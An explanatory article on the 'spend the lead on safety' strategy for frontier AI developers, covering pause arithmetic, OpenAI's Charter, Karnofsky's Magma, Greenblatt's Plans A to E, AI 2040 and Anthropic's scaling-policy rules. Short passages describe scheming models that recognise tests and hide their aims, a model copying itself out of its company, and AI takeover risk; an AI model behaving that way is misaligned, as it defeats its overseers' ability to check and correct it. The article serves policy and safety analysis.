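# Spending a lead on safety: should the leading AI developer pause near dangerous capabilities?

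## What does it mean for an AI developer to spend its lead on safety?

Spending a lead on safety is a strategy for an artificial intelligence (AI) company that is ahead of its competitors. As its models approach a dangerous capability, the company stops or slows work on making them more capable and uses its staff and computers to make its existing models safer. It can do this until a competitor catches up. The strategy uses up some or all of the company's lead and probably gives it a few months for safety work.

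The strategy concerns the few frontier developers, companies whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The usual examples are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. How much a company loses by slowing down while the others carry on depends on which activities it stops.

### How developers build a frontier model

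A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. Most of the model's general ability comes from this stage. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that pretraining can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

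The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developer shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. In the version Amodei described, human reviewers do the scoring. For programming and mathematics, a developer can often use automatic checks instead, such as whether the code runs. After reinforcement learning, the developer tests the model for dangerous behaviour, sometimes with outside groups.

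Internal use of a new model by the company's own staff can begin months before its release to customers. Staff use the model in their work, including the research that leads to the next model. During those months, the most capable model in the world may be one that the public has never seen.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is watching it. Unwatched behaviour is the hard part, because a model that passes every test may have the aims its developers wanted, or it may have learned to recognise tests and give the testers what they reward. Researchers call it scheming when a model deliberately hides its real aims. Finding out whether a model has the intended aims, and correcting it if it doesn't, is slow work and the main reason a developer would want extra months.

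### Why the threshold is usually automated AI research

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Thresholds can be set for different abilities. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 after finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But most versions of the proposal focus on automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. Each model could then help build a more capable successor, a loop called recursive self-improvement. The worry is that progress that used to take years would then take months.

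*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that the speed matters because catastrophic capabilities, for weapons or cyberattacks, would improve faster too, and governments might not notice them until it was too late for defensive measures or international talks. Theft would also become more dangerous. An ordinary model gets no more capable after it is stolen, but one that can do AI research could keep improving itself in the thief's hands, or on its own if it had copied itself out of the company.

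Where to draw the line is partly a choice. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which works through the decisions of an imaginary company, Magma, puts it at the point where AI makes AI software research more than about three times as fast. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for a cautious leading company, also uses a threefold figure, but for research labour, as an early marker and sets the pause later. By default, the company would pause when its models can automate both AI research and the technical safety research that has to accompany it.

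Published figures give a rough idea of how near this threshold is. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80 percent of the company's code, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Code is a poor proxy for research, since more of it does not mean better ideas. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced a more useful estimate after Anthropic let it review internal data and interview staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year before, and that help from AI was much of the reason, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. That is less than a threefold speed-up from AI, and well-specified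 tasks are the easiest part of research to automate, but it is close enough that the threshold is now a practical matter for the companies concerned.

### A lead in months

A lead is the time a rival would need, at its present pace, to reach the capability the leader has now. People also use the word for advantages in revenue, market share or release dates, which this definition excludes. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so four months is a reasonable lead to use as an example. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

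Suppose that the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of the rival's speed. Each month the rival covers one month's worth of progress and the leader covers s, so the gap shrinks by 1 − s. The lead therefore lasts L/(1 − s) months. With L = 4:

| Leader's speed, as a fraction of the rival's | Months until the rival draws level | Progress the leader makes meanwhile, in months at the rival's pace |
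|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 4 | 0 |
| ¼ | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| ½ | 8 | 4 |
| ¾ | 16 | 12 |

Slowing to half speed gives safety researchers eight months before the rival catches up, compared with four months for a full stop. But the leader's own models keep improving during the slowdown, and by the end they have made four months' worth of normal progress, as the last column shows. A safety method that worked on the model at the start may fail on the one at the end. A full stop avoids this problem because the models stay the same.

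A company doesn't have to spend its whole lead. If a company with a four-month lead stops completely for three months and then resumes at its rival's pace, it is still one month ahead. Three months at half speed would leave it two and a half months ahead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* has the company use most of its lead and save the rest, because the plan ends in a handover, when the developer starts relying on AI systems to carry on safety research with little human checking. Those systems will need time for that research before a less careful competitor catches up.

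The formula's weakest point is its assumption that the rival's pace is fixed. If the rival's research doubled in speed on the day the leader stopped, the four months would become two. This is a real possibility near the threshold, since the rival may also be about to automate its research.

### Four things a developer can stop

A pause is a stop to one named activity for a time. A developer can stop pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use or release, and each stop has different effects, so saying that a company has paused means little unless the activity is named.

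Stopping pretraining delays the next generation of models but doesn't stop research. Staff can still run small experiments and test new methods, so the next large run starts from a better recipe. When Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks in November 2026, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the delay, though far from all of it, UA.News reported. Suppose, again for illustration, that this research preserves a third of normal progress. A six-week pause would then shorten the lead by four weeks.

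How much a pause in reinforcement learning delays a developer depends on what other work has to wait for it. The developer still has the pretrained model, but without the skills that further training would have added. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning in August 2026 and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to The Rundown AI. If a company in that position can keep pretraining a successor at full speed, a short pause may make little difference once the successor is ready. If all its other work depends on the model in training, each week of the pause delays the company by about a week.

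The more capable a model is, the more progress a developer gives up by not using it internally. Anthropic has said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable successors. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes this rule as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. If the model would make such research 10 percent faster, going without it for 14 days loses about a day and a half of progress at the old pace. If it would double the speed, the loss is 14 days, and if it would triple it, 28. So the rule barely slows a developer whose models help only a little today, but it would cause a large delay at the threshold the proposal is about. Work on safety and security is exempt, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's announcements,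 objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies.

Holding back a release is an unusual case because the company still has the model, and if its researchers keep using it, the lead as defined above does not shrink. The company does lose income, which can reduce its capability later by leaving less money for chips. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called Anthropic's delays in launching models "costly". But according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote in October 2026 that keeping a model named Mythos from general release between February and June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He seems to have meant a lead in what customers can buy. A company could give up much of that lead and still be as far ahead as ever in the research that worries people.

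### One company or all of them

A company can spend its lead without anyone else's cooperation, but a coordinated slowdown requires several developers or states to slow together, by agreement or by law. If the leader and its rival both drop to half speed, the gap in capability between them stays the same, and the rival needs eight months to make the progress that used to take four. The leader keeps its lead, so the slowdown can last as long as the agreement does.

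The hard part is getting the agreement. When Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, it said that all the leading developers would have to take part and that they would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The request implies that the tools did not yet exist. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a more ambitious scheme, "Plan A", in which a verified deal between the United States and China would prohibit rapid automated AI research and delay superintelligence,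 meaning AI far beyond human ability, until about 2040.

A company can spend its own lead on safety without a treaty or inspectors, and it could start immediately. But it gets only as much time as its existing lead provides, and its rivals have no obligation to slow down too. Many in the industry think these limits rule the option out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up their view as "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

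Amodei's position has elements of both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same passage argues for slowing down. He rejects a halt to all AI development, but this is compatible with stopping one activity, such as pretraining, for some weeks. He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. His larger plan has three steps. Anthropic took the first alone when it committed to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The second, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and the third, coordination with China on safety, depend on others.

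### "Burning" the lead

Spending a lead is sometimes called "burning" it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a pause "in which the lead time is burned for safety", and uses the term "self immolation" for the extreme case in which a company stops raising capability and lets others overtake it. It argues that such a company could put all its resources into safety work, pass the results to whoever finishes first, and show governments by its sacrifice that the danger is real. However, it considers this quite unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company.

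The phrase also appears in *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a piece of fiction posted on a forum in April 2026 and written as a press report, which readers could easily mistake for news. In the story, Anthropic stops training new models, keeps its existing products going, gives no date for resuming, and so has "decided to burn the lead". Investors in AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in two days, several employees interview at competitors, and five governments call for emergency negotiations. The statements about the pause from Amodei and other real people are invented, and Claude wrote some of them.

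The story's pause is open-ended, so it is closer to self-immolation than to a budget of months. In the story, Amodei explains the decision with a reflection on maturity and patience, while the evidence behind it reaches the public mostly through anonymous leaks. One reader objected that Anthropic has always said it would act on compelling evidence, so a real pause would follow from something specific that had frightened the company, and that Anthropic would publish enough to frighten other specialists too. The delay Anthropic actually announced seven months later fits neither account, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

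## Who has proposed it, and on what terms?

The idea predates talk of burning leads by several years. OpenAI made a related promise in 2018, when it was a young non-profit laboratory. Since then, researchers, forecasters and the heads of two rival companies have proposed versions that differ on who holds the lead, how long it is and what the time is for. In most versions, a pause by one company alone is a fallback in case something better proves impossible.

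### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

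The promise applies when OpenAI is behind, whereas the usual proposal concerns the company in front, but it would still give the leader a longer pause. Suppose a careful developer is two months ahead of OpenAI and five months ahead of a third company. Without the promise, it could stop for two months before OpenAI caught up. If OpenAI kept its promise, the careful developer could stop for five months, with OpenAI's help, before the third company, which has promised nothing, caught up.

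The wording leaves OpenAI a good deal of freedom. The Charter names no outside judge of whether a competing project is safety-conscious, so OpenAI would presumably decide. The trigger also depends on a forecast, and experts might still disagree about whether AGI was two years away when it was two months away. OpenAI's later strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, restates the commitment more loosely, as a clause about assisting other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them".

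It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In *Our principles* (2026), published that April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five principles, none of which is to stand aside for a competitor. He does expect "periods" in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". A pause would fit that description, but Altman doesn't say what would trigger one or accept a duty to help a rival. Desmarais (2026) compared the old and new texts for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In a policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five new principles guide its work.

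But Altman did not formally withdraw the clause. His text never mentions the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact on 24 June 2026. However, the promise was missing from the principles that OpenAI said it was following, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

### A company with time in hand

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered the problem from the leader's side. He used what he called a nearcast, a way of answering strategic questions about advanced AI by supposing that it arrives in a world much like today's. His imaginary company, Magma, has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Magma has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else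 deploying such a system.

Those figures are longer than Magma's lead in the sense used here, because Karnofsky starts counting before Magma has built its system. If Magma needs ten months to build it and a rival could deploy one after sixteen, Magma has sixteen months to prepare but is only six months ahead. Karnofsky also noted that the whole episode could last longer than two years, since Magma would be trying to stay ahead throughout.

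In the scenario, Magma mainly holds back deployment, rather than stopping training runs, until it has some confidence in its systems. Meanwhile, it works on alignment and security. It also seeks deals with other companies, which could range from sharing information to a full merger. A rival that owns shares in Magma gains when Magma succeeds, so it has less reason to race. Magma can then prioritise alignment with less fear that someone careless will overtake it. OpenAI's clause would do something similar, except that OpenAI promised in advance to give way.

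But sharing information with rivals can be risky, because knowledge of how to make AI safe often overlaps with knowledge of how to make it powerful. Karnofsky suggested that Magma could share selectively, telling cautious developers about a danger or a safety method without publishing it. Somebody would have to decide which developers count as cautious, and he left open how.

Karnofsky also gave Magma help that no real company has, from an imagined agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. The agency, called IAIA after the international nuclear inspectorate, could be anything from a private non-profit to a body backed by a treaty. He assumed that Magma and IAIA both meant well and trusted each other, and he acknowledged that this was a rosy picture, chosen to show what strategies might be possible. The scenario can help work out what a well-meaning company could do,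 but it gives no reason to expect real companies to do it.

If the preparation succeeds, Magma has powerful systems it has reason to trust. It deploys them widely before less careful developers can offer anything comparable, and uses them to research still better systems so that the careful developers stay ahead. Karnofsky wanted safe technology to be broadly available, with the same governments in charge of the same populations as before.

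Even people who worried about AI were divided over whether such companies should exist. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky listed "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four kinds of useful work and called the category highly controversial. He observed that his readers often seemed to assume such projects do more harm than good. One likely reason is that a careful company has to get ahead before it is in a position to slow down, and trying to get ahead may make everyone else go faster.

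### Leads that no single company holds

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still thinks a "CERN for AI" would be the best path for the last few years before AGI, in order to improve safety, according to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, a listener's notes on an interview. The idea is to pool the work, and it takes its name from the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. According to the notes, he also thinks AI systems could go "off the rails" as they get closer to AGI, and that this needs different solutions from those for human misuse.

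Hassabis has a rough idea of when extra care should begin, but a shared project differs from a company stopping by itself. Google DeepMind could not set up a CERN for AI without other developers or governments, and Hassabis does not commit the company in this remark to waiting if they refuse.

Amodei wrote about spending a lead in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of what a model's weights are doing. Amodei wanted it because asking a model questions is a poor way to find out whether it lies. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but he feared that powerful AI might come first.

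He was writing about a lead held by countries. He thought that well-enforced limits on selling chips to China could put the United States and other democracies one or two years ahead. They might then "spend" part of that lead improving interpretability before building truly powerful AI, and still get there before China. Without the limits, he expected both sides to get there at the same time, and their rivalry to make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

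A national lead of that kind does little for a company acting alone. If the leading American developer were eighteen months ahead of the best Chinese one but only four months ahead of the next American one, it could pause alone for about four months before its American rival caught up. It could use more of the eighteen months only if the other American developers also slowed down, by agreement or because their government made them. Amodei's version is therefore closer to a coordinated slowdown than his wording suggests.

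He acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote, writing that he was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries would slow down to address risk, given how much money AI is worth. He compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with one's toe. He thought "truly compelling evidence" of danger would make a slowdown "just barely possible", and that interpretability was the likeliest source of that evidence. This is circular, because the slowdown is supposed to give interpretability time to mature, but interpretability may have to mature before anyone agrees to slow down. His proposed solution was for other companies and academics to put much more into interpretability research right away.

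### Plans A to E

By the mid-2020s some researchers thought that scenarios like Karnofsky's were not detailed enough to act on. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, took seriously the possibility that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. It said there were hardly any detailed public plans for this. It argued that Karnofsky's list and others like it were insufficient for the stakes, though nobody had meant them as complete plans.

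Josh Clymer and Ryan Greenblatt, both of whom the post thanks for comments, wrote their own plans. Clymer's *Planning for extreme AI risks* also has a company called Magma, but it acts on the threefold speed-up in AI software research, while Karnofsky's Magma acts on a forecast of transformative AI. A company can at least try to measure its own research speed, but the forecast may be wrong by years.

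Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, compared what could be done with different amounts of time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked his plans by how much political will they need:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which provides about ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly.
- Plan B relies on the US government, which secures one to three years.
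- Plan C relies on the leading AI company, which uses its own lead of two to nine months.
- Plan D has little backing inside the company. A small team does what it can with a limited amount of computing power.
- Plan E has almost no dedicated effort at all, so the main task is to create the will for one of the others.

Spending a company's lead on safety is Greenblatt's Plan C. The plans above it allow up to ten years, which is at least thirteen times the longest lead in Plan C and sixty times the shortest. With so little time, Greenblatt has the company aim for a quick and possibly rough handover to AI systems. He also estimates the risk under each plan and concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

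The same letters appear in work connected with the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on its blog, Nick Marsh calls Plan B "burn the lead". Under this plan, the US government builds a lead of at least a year with the most capable AI that people can still control, then uses up that lead on automated alignment research. It works with willing developers and sabotages those that refuse, Chinese ones in particular. This is much more aggressive than a company delaying its own training run, although the two policies can share a name.

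Marsh calls Plan C "slowdown". In this scenario, the managers of one or more leading companies are somewhat concerned about alignment, and the government is barely involved. The companies first gather as much computing power and influence as they can to go faster, so that they will have time to work on alignment later. Until such a company slowed down, outsiders would have trouble telling it from a Plan D company, whose leadership isn't concerned about alignment and means to race to the end.

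Marsh thinks Plan A is much better than the others but the least likely to happen, and that Plans C and D are the most likely. Plan C's weakness, in Marsh's view, is that without government oversight at least one company will almost certainly rush ahead, whatever the careful one does. Marsh therefore wants the government to understand the technology better and to prepare for a deal with China. Marsh and Greenblatt disagree less than it seems, because Marsh was advising a government, which has some power to bring Plan A about, while Greenblatt's conclusion suits people who work in AI companies and may have to manage without a government's help.

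### Plan C in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own recommendation, a US–China deal that delays superintelligence to 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise arrive in the scenario. *AI 2040* presents this deal, Plan A, as what should happen, not as a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would continue to develop AI under a "verified slowdown" and would be open about everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists the scenario's alternatives, including Plan C, which would spend some of the lead on safety, and Plan S, an indefinite halt.

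80,000 Hours reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of. He has little enthusiasm for a last-minute pause by developers acting alone. In one ending of his team's earlier scenario, AI 2027, such a pause leads to a good result, and many readers could have taken that as advice. But in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called it a "terrifying path" and warned against aiming for it.

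People around the project have nonetheless worked out Plan C in some detail, because it may be the option left if governments don't act. The draft AI 2040 alignment roadmap builds on Greenblatt's ideas, and one of its two starting assumptions is that a responsible company is in the lead. The company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of AI taking control, such as slowing down for several months. But they still lean towards going ahead, and would run a large risk of an AI takeover to improve their chances of winning. Calling such a company responsible suggests low expectations of the rest of the industry.

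The second assumption is that the leading company has a lead of 1 to 12 months before another American company or a foreign one overtakes it. With one month, the company could do little more than finish work it had already prepared, while with twelve it could start a research project, see it fail and try another.

The roadmap also applies Plan C to a case in which the US government regulates companies as strictly as it can without losing to China, but is unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects. There would be just as little time, but an American rival could no longer overtake the leader simply by being less careful. So Plan C is a plan for any company or government with little time and limited means.

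The people who wrote it describe it as rough research notes and expect companies to do something much less reasonable. It is their advice on how to use resources they consider too small for the job, and they don't claim that it makes AI safe.

### The terms side by side

| Version | Lead assumed | Trigger | What stops | Use of the time | Intended end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | None, since OpenAI is behind | A careful rival will probably build AGI within two years | OpenAI's competition with that rival | Helping the rival | AGI that benefits everyone, even if another project builds it |
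| Karnofsky's Magma, 2022 | More than 6 months and less than 2 years before others deploy | The company expects to have transformative AI within a year | Mainly deployment | Alignment, security, deals with rivals | Trusted AI in wide use, with careful developers ahead |
| Amodei, 2025 | 1 to 2 years, held by democracies over China | Truly powerful AI is near | Progress towards truly powerful AI, with no activity named | Interpretability and other safety work | Better-understood AI, which democracies reach first |
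| Plan B, as Marsh describes it | At least 1 year, held by the United States | The most capable AI that people can still control | Further growth in capability, by implication | Automated alignment research | Uncertain: dominance over China, a handover or a late deal |
| Plan C, in Greenblatt and in the AI 2040 roadmap | 2 to 9 months in the first, 1 to 12 in the second | In the roadmap, AI able to automate AI research and technical safety research | In the roadmap, growth in general capability | Work against misalignment, much of it by AI | A handover to AI systems |

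The assumed leads became shorter after 2022, though the change is smaller than it looks from the numbers. Magma's six to twenty-four months include time when it is still building its system. Greenblatt also separated cases that Karnofsky had grouped together. An eighteen-month lead falls within Magma's range, but Greenblatt puts that much time under Plan B, where a government secures it. The roadmap's range is wider at both ends than the one in Greenblatt's Plan C. These are all planning assumptions, so they can't show whether real leads have shrunk.

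The proposals have become clearer about where to stop. Karnofsky describes a company that prepares for a system it expects to build and avoids deploying it too early. In the roadmap, the company stops raising general capability at a particular level and keeps working with its existing models. Only the roadmap's pause gives rivals a chance to catch up in capability.

AI also does more of the safety work in the later plans. In Karnofsky's earlier scenario, Magma also uses AI for research, but only once it has grounds for trusting the systems. The roadmap calls for AI to do as much safety work as possible before the handover, including while its developers are still trying to establish whether they can trust it. That makes a short lead more useful, since AI can work faster than people. But the company then relies on AI systems for some of the safety research meant to check them.

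The final stage has changed most. Karnofsky hoped that AI would be widely available and that people would still govern the world much as usual. After the handover in the roadmap, AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors. They also make the strategic decisions, including how to deal with competitors, so the people inside the leading company no longer need a strategy of their own.

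## Why does Anthropic say it must be at the frontier, and what will it do if ahead?

Plan C depends on a responsible company being in the lead. Anthropic has long argued that careful developers should be at or near the frontier, and since February 2026 its safety policy has included a rule that applies if it is ahead. Most of the argument for being at the frontier applies equally to a company in second place.

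### The argument for taking part

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to build a technology they considered dangerous. Their justification is roughly that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, that research on making it safe requires access to very capable models, and that a careful developer with a competitive product can change how the rest of the industry behaves. If all of that is right, staying out would leave the technology to less careful developers.

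In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's recent version of the first step. Amodei writes that he came to believe people could change the size of the risk, so he had to ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. Because many companies can build it, he thinks how it is built matters enormously. This argument answers the charge that Anthropic is creating a danger that would not otherwise exist, and it applies whether or not Anthropic is ahead. But even if powerful AI is inevitable, a new competitor may make it arrive sooner. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can influence safety standards, which encourages others to race too.

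Safety research needs capable models because some problems don't appear in weak ones. For example, a model that can't keep up a long deception is of little use for testing ways to catch one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that responsible developers who stopped while others went on would lose their ability to do safety research. That is a reason not to fall far behind, but a model three months behind the best is usually good enough for this research. If a problem first appears in the leader's newest model, though, a company three months behind can't study it in its own models until the leader has been using such a model for three months.

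Amodei calls the third step the "race to the top". He says Anthropic's aim is to prove by its own conduct that a company can act responsibly, and to use market pressure to make others follow, rather than to finish a safe system before less careful companies do. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

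There is some evidence that this works. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, according to Anthropic's announcement of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that now have one. California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks by law. Governments were also pressing companies for safety policies in late 2023, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. But Anthropic was not in the lead then. Most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the strongest model, so OpenAI copied a company that was behind it. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei accepts that a company can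 race to the top from second or joint first place.

Most of the practices that have spread this way, such as writing a risk framework or filtering questions about biological weapons, don't make a company fall behind its rivals. But if a company paused for a long time, a rival that didn't pause too would gain several months. So the success of the 2023 policy is weak evidence that others would follow Anthropic in slowing down.

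That leaves two reasons to want a lead. One is that only a company that is ahead can stop for months without falling behind. Holden Karnofsky, who imagined the company Magma in 2022 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has given the other, which is that the leader can most credibly propose that everyone stop. If a company that is behind proposes it, rivals can dismiss the proposal as self-interest.

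In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap with the best publicly available models had narrowed. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and taken most of the public's attention. This is the company's own account, and delaying the release need not have reduced its lead in capability.

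### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

The 2023 policy relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards before going further. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what they would require.

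Anthropic originally said that its safety system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

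Williams and Freund trace the exceptions to this promise. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

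A smaller dispute came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic hadn't publicly done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model is approaching the threshold, and Obsolete found none for ASL-4 in the new policy. Anthropic had recorded the change in a document linked from its website, where few people would have noticed it.

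By early 2026 Anthropic was close to its next threshold, a model that could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the policy then in force, if a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 24 February, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. The timing looks convenient, though Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for it since February 2025.

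The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it can change. The demanding safeguards for more capable models are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason is that it sees a collective action problem, and fears that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

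The announcement also describes what went wrong with the old approach. Anthropic had expected that models would visibly cross its thresholds, and that this would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Slower studies finished after more powerful models had come out. Washington became more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards the old policy envisioned were also more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it will require help from national security agencies.

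Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified one threshold and added a sentence on pausing. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 gave more power over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, and changed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest as of early December.

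### The rule for "Anthropic in the lead"

The rule is in a short appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do, and its wording has not changed since February. It applies when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

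In February, a "highly capable" model meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Since July, a model can qualify in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling is a high bar because progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together produce a ninefold increase in a normal year. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

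The July revision also settled a case people had raised, in which AI systems greatly speed up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold by the second route, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasons that the trend could simply continue. But the company might then be relying heavily on AI for its research without being required to delay.

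METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the threshold may not be far off. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it, because the policy counts capabilities as a whole and compares the pace with the fastest progress over at least three generations of models built without much help from AI.

Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has clear evidence that every competitor is well behind. It often won't have that evidence, since companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic admits in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Anthropic also doesn't define "soon".

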